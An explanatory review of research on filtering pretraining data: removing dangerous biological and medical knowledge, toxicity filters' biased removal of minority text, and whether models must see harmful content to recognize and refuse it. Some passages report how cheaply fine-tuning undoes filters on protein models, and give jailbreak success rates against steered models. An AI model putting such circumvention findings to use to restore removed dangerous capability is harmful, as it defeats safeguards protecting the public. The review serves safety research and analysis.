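The argument doesn't apply to open-weight models, because the developer can't monitor them. O'Brien thinks reasonable people can disagree about the downsides of filtering a hosted model like Claude, which has other safeguards, but that developers of open-weight models have few alternatives to filtering. For hosted models, he favours the split that Rathi and Radford suggest, in which only registered scientists can use the full version. Wei was explaining a choice Anthropic had made about its own hosted models, so he and O'Brien could both be right about the systems they work on.

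### Do larger models need less of the missing text?

Rathi and Radford's medical filter became more effective as models got larger, and Maiwald and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Roland and colleagues found the same trend in language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. These results count against the suspicion, raised by some participants in the same discussion, that filtering would stop working as models got better at inferring the missing information.

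Maiwald and colleagues found the same effect in protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences as ordinary language models learn from text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. One test measured the correlation between the models' predictions and laboratory measurements of mutations, where 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

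The gap widened because the unfiltered models improved faster, but the filtered models improved too. The risk of misuse depends more on what a model can do than on how far it falls behind an otherwise identical unfiltered model. A large filtered model could be more dangerous than a small unfiltered one, even if the filter's measured effect keeps growing. These models are all far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and they answered without the long written reasoning that leading models now use.

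Results are mixed on whether larger models need more fine-tuning to undo filtering. Glarou and Jaggi needed slightly less medical text to undo their filter as their models grew, 100,000 tokens instead of 130,000. The protein models needed more fine-tuning as they grew, because the larger ones had a wider gap to close. O'Brien wrote that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, another group that studies pretraining, wanted to properly study how filtering works at different scales but lacked the compute, and hoped to do so in the second half of 2026.

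### Filtering in released models

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all mentioned removing harmful content from pretraining data in 2025 releases, according to O'Brien and colleagues. None of the releases stated precisely what the developer removed, how much of it there was, or how much difference removing it made. Companies may leave out these details to protect commercial secrets and avoid copyright lawsuits, according to EleutherAI's account of the project. Without the details, outsiders can't tell a thorough filter from a token one.

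Claude Opus 4 is among the models whose documentation mentions filtering. When Anthropic released it in May 2025, the company still couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific background obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic activated stricter protections as a precaution, which shows that it didn't consider filtering sufficient on its own. The company didn't publish results for an unfiltered version, so it's unclear whether the filter failed.

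Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they exclude, and Maiwald and colleagues describe two examples. Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, was trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. This made it much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but it lost little elsewhere. In 2025, other researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the excluded genomes and improved some of its dual-use capabilities. They couldn't say how much of the filter's effect they had reversed, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare against.

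Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models on data without viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up about 4.8% of the entries. This made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but hardly changed their performance on others. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. It cost about $15 in computing time for the model with 650 million parameters and between $47 and $79 for the one with 3 billion. The cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but biological models are usually small.

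An attacker would also face little of the searching and sorting that O'Brien and colleagues rely on as an obstacle, because most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases.

More encouragingly for filtering, they also found that models trained without certain families of viruses did worse on those families but about as well on the rest, which suggests that the models couldn't easily generalise from one family to another. Maiwald and colleagues therefore favour restricting access to the most sensitive data as well as filtering it. Restricting access would slow an attacker who needs the data for fine-tuning, but it wouldn't affect sequences that people have already copied, and biologists who study those viruses would have to apply for data they now download freely.

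## What toxicity filters remove by mistake

A toxicity filter is meant to make a model insult and threaten people less often, not to keep dangerous facts from it. Removing a harmless page by mistake therefore makes nobody safer, and the model doesn't learn what the page would have taught it.

Much of the research uses Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. It defines toxic text as language that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*). People rated comments from online forums by this standard, and the classifier was trained to predict their ratings. Its score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is, so a text that scores 0.9 isn't necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.5.

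### Words, tone and use

A rude reply can drive people out of a comment thread, but most web pages aren't replies, and they may contain offensive or explicit words for good reasons. A court report on a harassment case may quote the slur a man shouted at his neighbour because readers need to know what he did. A survivor's testimony may describe an assault explicitly because vaguer words would hide what happened. A guide to counter-speech (ways of answering online abuse) may print a dozen abusive comments with a suggested reply to each. Some groups have also reclaimed slurs and use them among themselves as friendly or neutral words.

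All four texts share their vocabulary with abuse, and the guide shares its tone too, but their writers use the words for different purposes. A sentence with no offensive words, such as "People like that shouldn't be teaching our children," can still be as hateful as a slur. Unlike a word list, a classifier that reads the whole passage can learn some of these distinctions.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) collected examples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In one, a film reviewer praises two characters, "a blonde baby dyke" and a drag queen who seems to represent the activist Sylvia Rivera. Automatic systems flagged the sentence, but human annotators would have kept it. The annotators, two linguistics students, read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. That figure probably doesn't hold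 for web text in general, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed.

Toxicity filters are especially likely to remove long documents by mistake. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that books had more profane and sexual content than any other source in the Pile, but were also among the best-written text. Documents that Perspective rated as highly toxic were about 3.5 times as long as the average in the Pile. A filter that works on whole documents can discard a novel because of a few scenes.

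### The cost to the model

Longpre and colleagues also measured how filtering affects a model. They made filtered versions of the Pile and of C4, a cleaned copy of web pages from 2019, by removing every document that scored above a chosen Perspective threshold. They then pretrained a new model with 1.5 billion parameters on each version. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents.

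To measure toxic output, they then gave the models prompts and scored the continuations with Perspective. To measure how well the models recognized toxicity, they fine-tuned each one on labelled examples of offensive and hateful language and tested it on new examples. They also fine-tuned the models to answer ordinary questions and tested them on about 30 datasets. The table shows the percentage changes for C4, compared with a model trained on the full dataset.

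| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognizing toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (inverse filter) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

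The strictest filter halved toxic output, but the model became worse at recognizing toxicity. Most of the decline was on DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult examples. Accuracy on its last round fell from 84.2% to 75.6%, while accuracy on an easier test, Toxigen, fell by less than one percentage point. The models were fine-tuned on labelled examples before testing, but this didn't make up for the data the filter had removed from pretraining.

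The smaller differences in the table may be noise, because Longpre and colleagues trained only one model for each setting. They report two sets of recognition scores for the model trained on all of C4, and these differ by almost 2 points on one of the four tests. But the two sets have nearly the same average, and the losses grow steadily as the filter gets stricter.

Question answering got worse in every subject area when the filter's threshold was 0.5 or lower. With the strictest filter, scores fell by 4.4% on questions from web sources and by 3.8% on questions based on Wikipedia. Longpre and colleagues note that this may be because the models trained on filtered data had less text to learn from, since nothing replaced what the filter removed.

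Their other experiments suggest that the amount of text isn't the main reason. Removing all the code and mathematics from the Pile, 19% of the data, barely changed question answering or recognition. Removing the books, only 7% of the data, lowered question answering by 2.7% and recognition by 1.3%. When the researchers removed more than half of C4 because a classifier rated it low in quality, both scores rose slightly. The documents that Perspective flags therefore seem to be more useful than average, perhaps because many of them are long and well written.

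Filtering training data may also be an inefficient way to get polite output. Welbl and colleagues filtered C4 much more strictly, at a threshold of 0.05, which left only 22% of the documents. They gave each model harmless prompts and had it continue each one 25 times. The chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 44% for a model trained on all of C4 to 17% for the model trained on the most strictly filtered data.

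They then left the training data unfiltered and used a second classifier to check the output. They had the model generate up to four versions of each continuation and kept the first one with a very low toxicity score, or the lowest-scoring one if none scored that low. This reduced the chance to 5%, and using both methods reduced it to 1%. But users of an open-weight model can switch this check off.

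### Text by and about minorities

Toxicity filters mistakenly remove some people's writing more than others'. The best-known case is the original C4, whose creators removed every page containing any word from a public blocklist of about 400 obscene and offensive terms. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of C4 with and without this filter.

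The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but these contained 21% of the tokens. Removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the rest, since a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics.

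The blocklist was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of the removed pages and judged 22% of those containing "lesbian" and 36% of those containing "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these were about same-sex marriage. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind the blocklist was meant to remove, but it also removed many that a model could have used to learn about gay people's lives outside pornography.

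Dodge and colleagues also estimated each document's dialect with a model trained on tweets. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These labels are rough, because such a model can easily misjudge a web page. African American English was scarce mainly for other reasons, since it made up 0.07% of the finished corpus and, judging by the removal rate, only about 0.11% before the blocklist was applied.

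In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied several methods for reducing toxic output to GPT-2 after its pretraining and found a related effect. They measured the model's perplexity, which is higher when it predicts a text less well. Using a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it wrote doubled its perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets mentioning minority identities such as "gay" or "Muslim". When given tweets in African American English to continue, all the treated models tended to change the subject.

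Xu and colleagues trace this to the labelled comments that toxicity classifiers learn from. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse is also aimed at minorities, so the names of these groups appear unusually often in toxic comments. A classifier can therefore learn to treat the dialect or a group's name as a sign of toxicity. Xu and colleagues changed a finished model instead of filtering its pretraining data, but a pretraining filter trained on the same labels would learn the same errors. Welbl and colleagues filtered pretraining data and also found that reducing toxicity made models worse at predicting text by and about marginalized groups.

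Those studies are from 2021, and developers now have better classifiers. But when Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 12 open pretraining corpora in *Data Caricatures*, they found African American Language in as little as 0.007% of documents. Most of the language, toxicity and quality filters they tested were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026), the most systematic recent comparison, matched names in Common Crawl to a database of 10.8 million people and counted how many mentions each of seven filters removed. For the C4 blocklist, the main gap was between women and men. It removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, compared with 3.0% and 1.6% for women and men from post-colonial countries and minorities.

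Some of that gap comes from pornography, which the blocklist is meant to remove. Among the Western women in sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers flagged, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. But word lists also match harmless text. The C4 blocklist's most frequent match was "dick", which is also a man's name. The top five matches for a second list, aimed at hate speech, included "slave" and "married to".

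Quality filters, by contrast, removed more mentions of men, but they could not replace a toxicity filter. One that favoured pages resembling popular links on Reddit discarded 45% of all sentences but only about 31% of those that toxicity filters had flagged as harmful, so flagged sentences were more likely than average to be kept. This is consistent with Longpre and colleagues' finding that their quality filters raised toxic output by 7% to 11%.

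Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues looked at groups instead of named people. Among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, the C4 blocklist flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Sexual vocabulary therefore accounts for a larger share of the flags on text about transgender people. These percentages don't measure how often each group's text is removed overall, because they leave out every sentence that passed all four filters.

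Outsiders can't tell how much of this applies to the newest models. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that developers have become less open about filtering. Several reports don't mention any filter for harmful content, and others describe one in a sentence or two, with no word list or threshold to test.

### Women in DALL·E 2's images

Image models can have the same problem. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) explains how the company removed violent and sexual pictures from its image generator's training data. OpenAI set the filters to catch nearly all such pictures, even if they also removed many harmless ones, because it reasoned that it could teach a model something new later but would struggle to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't break OpenAI's content rules.

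To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version produced less explicit imagery, as intended. But when OpenAI asked for pictures of "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, and the filtered version drew almost only men.

OpenAI then counted words in the image captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The company suggests that pictures of women on the web may be sexualized more often, and that the classifiers may have been biased against harmless pictures of women. The drop in "woman" relative to "man", about 9%, seems too small to remove nearly all female chief executives, so the model may have exaggerated the imbalance, or the filters may have removed more women from some kinds of picture than from others.

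The remedy was to give more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filters had made rarer. OpenAI illustrates this with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, twice as many cats as dogs remain, so counting each dog picture twice restores the balance.

Real images don't come in two neat categories, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers of images from each. The weight was the ratio of the two probabilities:

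weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. OpenAI used a simple classifier because it wanted the classifier to learn which broad kinds of image had become rarer. A more powerful one might have learned to copy the filter's individual decisions.

With the weights applied, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values. After fine-tuning with the weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where OpenAI had noticed a bias. Reweighting can make the remaining pictures of women count for more, but it can't restore a kind of picture that the filter removed entirely.

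### Better classifiers and replacement text

Defenders of filtering can reply that crude filters cause these mistakes. A classifier that accounted for context would keep the court report and the survivor's testimony, and developers could make up for any remaining loss with similar but harmless text.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that the company relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images for DALL·E 3 and relied more on specific ones, such as one for graphic sexualization. This left more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's comparison, Perspective had almost no gender gap, removing between 0.11% and 0.13% of mentions in all four groups. But the researchers used a high threshold of 0.8, and a filter that removes so little can't produce a large gap. The classifier used for Dolma, another open training corpus,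 also removed less than 1% of mentions in every group, but its removal rate was three times as high for Western women (0.9%) as for Western men (0.3%).

The evidence for replacing filtered text is mostly indirect. OpenAI's reweighting works much like repeating some of the remaining images, and O'Brien and colleagues protected their models' general knowledge of biology by replacing weapons-related papers with harmless ones. None of the experiments on toxic text described here replaced what the filter removed. A developer could try replacement by adding court reports, medical advice and more writing in African American English, as long as people or a better classifier checked the additions first.

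Even a perfect classifier might not preserve a model's ability to recognize abuse, because the model may learn this partly from the abusive text that the filter is supposed to remove. Longpre and colleagues also tested the C4 blocklist. On the Pile, it removed 29% of the data, while the Perspective classifier removed 19% at a threshold of 0.5. Toxic output fell by about the same amount, 28% with the blocklist and 27% with Perspective, but the models' ability to recognize toxicity fell by 1.6% in both cases.

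## Must a model see harmful content to handle it?

Longpre and colleagues found that deleting abusive text from training data can make a model worse at recognizing abuse. Some researchers go further and argue that such filtering makes a model less safe, because a model can't respond well to something it has learned nothing about. Rathi and Radford trace the argument to *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), a short essay by Jeff Wu about how to train an anti-racist language model.

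If a developer deletes every racist document from the pretraining data, a user can still ask the model for an essay defending a racist thesis. The model may write a passable one, because it has learned how essays work and has trained on statements that resemble the thesis, and nothing in its training has taught it to respond differently. Wu instead proposes keeping the racist documents and treating pretraining as "learning knowledge". A later fine-tuning stage, for "learning behavior", would then teach the model to respond to such requests by arguing against the thesis. In what he calls a very imperfect analogy, Wu says that parents who want an anti-racist child should teach the child about racism and how to combat it, rather than shelter the child from it.

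Wu admits that fine-tuning takes more work than filtering, because someone has to produce good example answers and the developer has to decide what a good answer is. A cautious filter lets the developer put off that decision. Wu counts this against filtering, since users will send the requests anyway. He had no strong opinion about which method developers should use in 2021.

### Three premises

The argument that later researchers took from the essay has three premises. A model must recognize harmful content to handle it well, it must have trained on such content to recognize it, and filtering removes that content from the training data. If all three are true, a filtered model will handle harmful content worse than an unfiltered one.

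An assistant plausibly has to recognize a harmful request to refuse it or argue with it. Recognition matters less for dangerous knowledge, since a model that lacks the knowledge is little help to an attacker even if it doesn't recognize the request as harmful.

Wu never claims that a model must see harmful content to recognize it, and one of his predictions suggests otherwise. He expected filtering to work less well as models improved, because a better model could infer the intent behind a racist request without having trained on anything similar. Wu saw this as a reason to give up on filtering, since a model that understands the request can also fulfil it. But a model that can infer the intent could also learn to refuse on that basis, without having trained on racist text.

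Filtering does not completely remove a model's exposure to a harmful subject. Every filter misses some text, and post-training can bring the subject back in small amounts, for instance when a developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

Two experiments have tested in detail whether exposure to harmful content improves a model's ability to recognize it, and whether better recognition leads to better handling. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the training data and measured how well the models recognized toxicity and how easily they could be made polite. Rathi and Radford removed medical text instead. They also compared a thorough filter with a leaky one, which shows what happens when filtering removes only part of the exposure.

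### Probes, steering and entanglement

Both experiments measure recognition inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a classifier that checks whether a weighted sum of these numbers exceeds a cut-off. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples, such as toxic and harmless sentences. If it then classifies new sentences correctly, the activations contain the distinction in a simple form. This doesn't prove that the model uses the distinction when it writes an answer.

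The probe's weights also define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's toxicity score rises along it. Steering shifts the model's activations away from the toxic end of that direction as the model writes, to change its output. Li and colleagues used inference-time intervention, a version of steering that shifts the activations of only some attention heads, the components that combine information from different words.

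Steering has side effects if the toxicity direction overlaps with the direction of something harmless. Li and colleagues measure this overlap with a quantity they call entanglement. If *v*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, scaled to length 1, then:

entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other features *j*

The dot product of two such directions is the cosine of the angle between them. Entanglement is 0 if a feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. The formula ignores the sign because moving along one direction also affects a feature that points the opposite way.

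Suppose toxicity has the direction (1, 0) and frank talk about sex has the direction (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine similarity is 0.8. Pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity then also moves them 0.8 units away from frank talk about sex, which makes the model more polite but also more prudish.

A model can't avoid some overlap if it represents more features than it has dimensions. Three directions in a plane, for instance, can at best be spaced so that each pair has a cosine of 0.5, ignoring the sign. For *N* features in *M* dimensions, the most entangled feature has an entanglement of at least:

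√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1) × *M*))

Li and colleagues built a toy case with 12 features in 4 dimensions, where the lowest possible entanglement is √(8/44), or about 0.43. They trained tiny models on sequences from three artificial sources, with four distinct sequences per source, and varied how much text one source contributed. Features of the other two sources ended up with an entanglement of around 0.8, meaning that a unit push along one feature's direction moves its nearest neighbour by about 0.8. Features of the third source were even more entangled when its text was scarce, and their entanglement dropped towards 0.8 as the models got more examples.

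Li and colleagues suggest that toxicity in a cleaned corpus is like the scarce source in the toy case. The model has too few examples to learn a separate direction for toxicity, so steering away from it damages other things. Adding toxic text should help. But one feature can become less entangled at the expense of others, and the toy case can't show which features would become more entangled in a real model.

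### Adding 4chan to clean text

Li and colleagues had another reason to expect that toxic text would help. Earlier research suggested that post-training only bypasses the parts of a model that produce toxic text, rather than removing them. If developers can't remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, they might do better to strengthen it so that the model can detect when its own output is toxic.

They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus a varying amount of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised the proportion of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points and trained two models on each mixture. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so the total rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

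Even the models trained without 4chan text had trained on some toxic text. Longpre and colleagues' filter gave 24% of C4's documents a toxicity score above 0.5. The experiment therefore compares higher and lower exposure to toxic text, and doesn't test a model with no exposure.

When the researchers asked the models whether statements from Toxigen were toxic, accuracy rose steadily with the proportion of 4chan text in their training data. The researchers also trained a probe on every attention head, using 8,960 Toxigen statements that people had labelled. Average probe accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The gain was small, but the 4chan model also had more of the highly accurate heads that steering relies on. The interval seems to reflect variation among the heads of these two models,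 so it may understate how much the gap would vary if the models were retrained.

The researchers also listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 11 toxic items for the 4chan model and about 6 for the other model.

To make the models less toxic, they then tried a prompt asking for respectful and unbiased output, steering 30 attention heads at three strengths, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. Each model continued 3,000 Toxigen prompts and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations. Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. The table compares models trained with no 4chan text and with 10%. Loss is the model's error in predicting ordinary web text, so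 a rise means the treatment has damaged its general ability.

| Treatment | Toxigen, 0% | Toxigen, 10% | Real Toxicity Prompts, 0% | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
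| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model, but with any of the treatments it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. The prompt is perhaps the most informative result because it needs no probe and no change to the model. It nearly halved the 4chan model's score on Real Toxicity Prompts but did almost nothing for the clean model. DPO also worked much better on the 4chan model. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the 4chan model's scores by 12 and 20 points and the clean model's by only 2 or 3, but the two ended up close together because the 4chan model had started out more toxic.

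The steering results are weaker evidence for the entanglement explanation than they first seem. If the toxicity direction were less entangled in the 4chan model, steering should do less damage to everything else, but strong steering raised that model's loss by 0.61 and the clean model's by only 0.28. The same setting may push one model harder than the other, so it is fairer to compare the models at similar losses. On Toxigen, the 4chan model is still clearly ahead, scoring 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, compared with 19.8 at 2.88 for the clean model. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the advantage nearly disappears. The 4chan model scores 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and the clean model scores 13.3 at 2.88. Li and colleagues also inferred entanglement in the Olmo models from the probes rather than measuring it, since nobody has a full list of a real model's features to compare.

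They also tested jailbreaks, using a method that searches for a string of characters to make a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the method succeeded on 80% of 200 requests with the clean model and 82% with the 4chan model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%, respectively. The steered models differ by only 15 requests, which could be chance.

Toxicity after steering was lowest with about 10% toxic data. Above that it rose again, though it stayed below that of the clean model. With DPO, 10% and 15% did about equally well. Li and colleagues don't present 10% as a general rule and say that developers should find the right amount by experiment. Their models had a billion parameters and trained on about 20 billion tokens. For a larger model trained on trillions of tokens, an ordinary corpus might already contain enough toxic text.

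4chan differs from C4 in more than its toxicity. It is also a forum, full of slang, quarrels and short replies that are scarce in C4. A control with the same amount of polite forum text would have shown how much of the benefit came from toxicity. The researchers did check general knowledge, which hardly changed, with MMLU accuracy staying between 31.2% and 32.8% at equal numbers of training tokens.

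A best dose of toxic data exists only for models that someone then detoxifies with a prompt or steering. A user of an open-weight model can skip both, which leaves the more toxic base model. *No Safe Dose* (2026) measures unsafe output directly in image generators. Models trained only on images that one automatic judge called safe still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. When the researchers kept only images that four judges all called safe, the rate fell to 13.6%. The models therefore didn't need to train on images the judges recognized as unsafe to produce unsafe ones, much as Wu expected that a filtered language model could still write a racist essay. All four judges may also have missed some unsafe images.

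### Broader kinds of harmful text

Other researchers have found that removing harmful text in general can also backfire. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared a model trained on raw web text with one trained only on the documents rated safest. After both were fine-tuned on harmless mathematics, attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time against the raw-text model and 43.8% against the safe-text model. Adding rewritten versions of the unsafe text to the safe documents in training lowered the rate to 33.6%.

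Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, ran a larger test, training four 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model trained only on safe text. The other three also trained on material made from harmful documents, such as rewritten versions that explained the danger, and requests paired with refusals. One got this material from the start, one after 20% of pretraining and one after 60%. With ordinary text generation, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four. Probes could also separate safe from harmful web text somewhat better in models that got the extra material early.

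These results support the claim that a model needs to learn about harm, but not that it needs to see harmful text in its original form. The extra material also included refusals, so the models may have become safer by learning to refuse rather than by getting better at recognising harm. No model in the comparison trained on ordinary unfiltered text, so the experiment can't show whether that would have worked as well.

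### Removing medicine word by word

Rathi and Radford tested the argument on a subject, medicine, instead of a tone. They chose medicine over a dangerous subject because models small enough for them to train would have too little dangerous ability to measure. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

The researchers labeled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which people can describe in words. About 600 features of an existing Google model concerned medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. The second rule catches whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", where only the last word is medical by itself. The researchers then trained a much smaller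 classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole corpus. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" is a medical word in one article and a computing term in another.

The researchers tried two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. Masking keeps the medical words as context, but the model doesn't learn to predict them. Removal also replaces the words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. The researchers trained a third set of models on data with whole documents removed.

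Only about 23% of documents contained no medical words. The document filter removed 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. It therefore deleted a lot of harmless text and left medical words scattered through the rest of the corpus.

The researchers expressed the effect as a compute slowdown, which compares the compute used to train a filtered model with the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical papers equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. In smaller models, token masking was about ten times less effective when it began only after the first 40% of training.

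Prediction error is an indirect measure of knowledge, so Rathi and Radford also asked the models questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and about as well as the unfiltered model on non-medical subjects, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. On ordinary health questions, such as whether lung cancer can be cured, a judging model rated the token-filtered models' answers as correct at least ten times less often than the unfiltered model's, and the drop was smaller for the document-filtered model.

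Restoring the filtered knowledge can take less training than the large slowdown suggests. The researchers fine-tuned their models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they did the same with an unfiltered model after applying RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representation of a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing masking took 3 times as many, and undoing removal took 13 times as many. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model had a far higher prediction error on medical text than any filtered model, but most of that effect vanished within a few steps.

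### Teaching filtered models to refuse

Rathi and Radford's results suggest that a model can recognize content that was filtered out of its training data. They trained linear probes to tell medical text from other text, and the probes worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones. Probes on small token-filtered models did somewhat worse, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

The researchers then tested whether the 1.8-billion-parameter models, which they had already trained to chat, could learn when to refuse. They fine-tuned the models to refuse health questions but answer general requests as usual. A well-trained model should refuse new health questions and nothing else.

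The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but it did not refuse general requests notably more often. The masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused general requests nearly as often as health questions, so it had mostly learned to refuse without learning when to do so.

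Some of that failure depended on the form of the refusal. When the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model seldom refused general requests. It was still slightly worse than the unfiltered model at refusing health questions.

These results count against the argument's conclusion, at least for a subject like medicine, and weaken its assumption about recognition. By the probe's measure, the unfiltered model could identify medical text at least as well as the token-removal model, yet it refused half as often, so something other than recognition was limiting its refusals. One plausible cause is that the unfiltered model had useful answers and chat training had taught it to give them, which left refusal training with a stronger habit to overcome than in a model without those answers.

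The filtered models still had some exposure. They saw many real health questions during refusal training, and the probes learned from labelled medical text. The experiment therefore shows that a model can get the exposure it needs late in training, from questions without answers. A developer could do the same for weapons by writing dangerous-sounding requests for refusal training that contain no instructions. This fits Wu's expectation that better models would need less fine-tuning data to learn how to behave.

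### Unfamiliar subjects and familiar words

Li and colleagues found that exposure to harmful content helps a model handle it, whereas Rathi and Radford found that a model can do without it. Rathi and Radford argue that the results don't conflict, because the tasks differ. A model that has never trained on medical words only has to detect that a medical question is unlike its training data. Recognizing toxicity does require exposure, in their view, because the model has already seen the same words in harmless sentences. "Vermin" appears in pest-control guides, for example, so a model has to distinguish its use about rats from its use about immigrants.

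If this is right, more thorough removal should make a subject easier to refuse. The results mostly fit. Removal, which hides medical words completely, worked best. Masking, which leaves the words visible, did about as well as no filtering. Document filtering, which leaves many of the words in other documents, did worse than no filtering, so partial exposure can be worse than full exposure. A document-filtered model has trained on enough medical text for the subject to seem familiar, but perhaps not enough to learn where it begins and ends.

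If this explanation is right, a filtered model should also be poor at making distinctions within the missing subject, since everything in it is equally unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford tested this by training probes to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Token-filtered models did substantially worse than unfiltered ones, while document-filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones. But this test used only the smallest models, with 61 million parameters. The gap in telling medical text from other text was also largest in small models, so the weakness within medicine might shrink with size too.

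If it doesn't shrink, it limits what a developer can do with such a model. For example, a developer may want an assistant that explains how vaccines work but refuses to explain how to make a virus spread more easily. A model trained without virology could learn to refuse both requests or answer both, but would struggle to tell them apart. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their method doesn't allow fine control over several parts of a removed subject.

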